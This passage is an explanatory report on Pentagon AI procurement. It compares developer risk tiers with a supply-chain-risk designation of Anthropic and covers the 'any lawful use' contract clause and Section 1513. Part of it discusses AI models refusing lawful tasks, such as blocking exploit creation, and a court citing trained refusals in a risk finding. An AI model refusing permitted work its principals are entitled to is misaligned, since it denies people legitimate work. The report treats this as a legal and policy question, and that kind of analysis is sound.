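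| | Developer's top capability tier | Supply-chain-risk designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | The Secretary of War |
| What it covers | A particular model | All of the company's products and services |
| What led to it | Tests of dangerous abilities | A dispute about permitted uses |
| Effect on a defence contractor | Depends on changes to the product or its terms | May have to remove the products from Pentagon work |
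| How it can end | The developer revises the rating | The Pentagon withdraws it or a court overturns it |

Anthropic's designation affects a defence contractor far more than a risk tier does. OpenAI rated Astra Critical but kept it on sale with extra monitoring, while the designation covered even Anthropic's weakest model. Better safeguards against misuse would not lift the designation, because the Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted the use of its models too much.

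The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could eventually connect developers' risk tiers to vendor bans. The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Every developer that puts a model in a high tier does something similar, because refusals are a standard safeguard. If a model refused a lawful task the Pentagon wanted done, the Pentagon could cite the refusal as evidence of a supply chain risk. The court did not decide that ordinary safety refusals are enough to show such a risk, but a contractor choosing a model for military work has reason to ask what it will refuse to do.

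### AI rules in Pentagon contracts

The Pentagon had already adopted a policy against suppliers' limits on how it uses their AI. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

This can leave a contractor with conflicting agreements. If it sells the Pentagon a planning tool built on a developer's model, it must allow the government any lawful use, but its agreement with the developer may forbid some of those uses. The safeguards that come with a high tier can cause a similar conflict. The general version of OpenAI's Astra blocks requests to create exploits, but creating an exploit can be lawful military work. The contractor would need to obtain a restricted cyber model or tell the Pentagon before signing that the tool won't create exploits.

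Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. This is closer to a security standard for AI itself than the "any lawful use" policy, which concerns what the military may do with AI, or the safeguarding clause, which concerns the information a contractor sends to an AI system. The section instructs the department, so contractors have no obligations under it until the requirements reach their contracts. If the Pentagon varied those requirements with a model's abilities, the developer's rating would be one obvious source of evidence, but officials might prefer their own test, like the classified one the National Security Agency uses under June's executive order.
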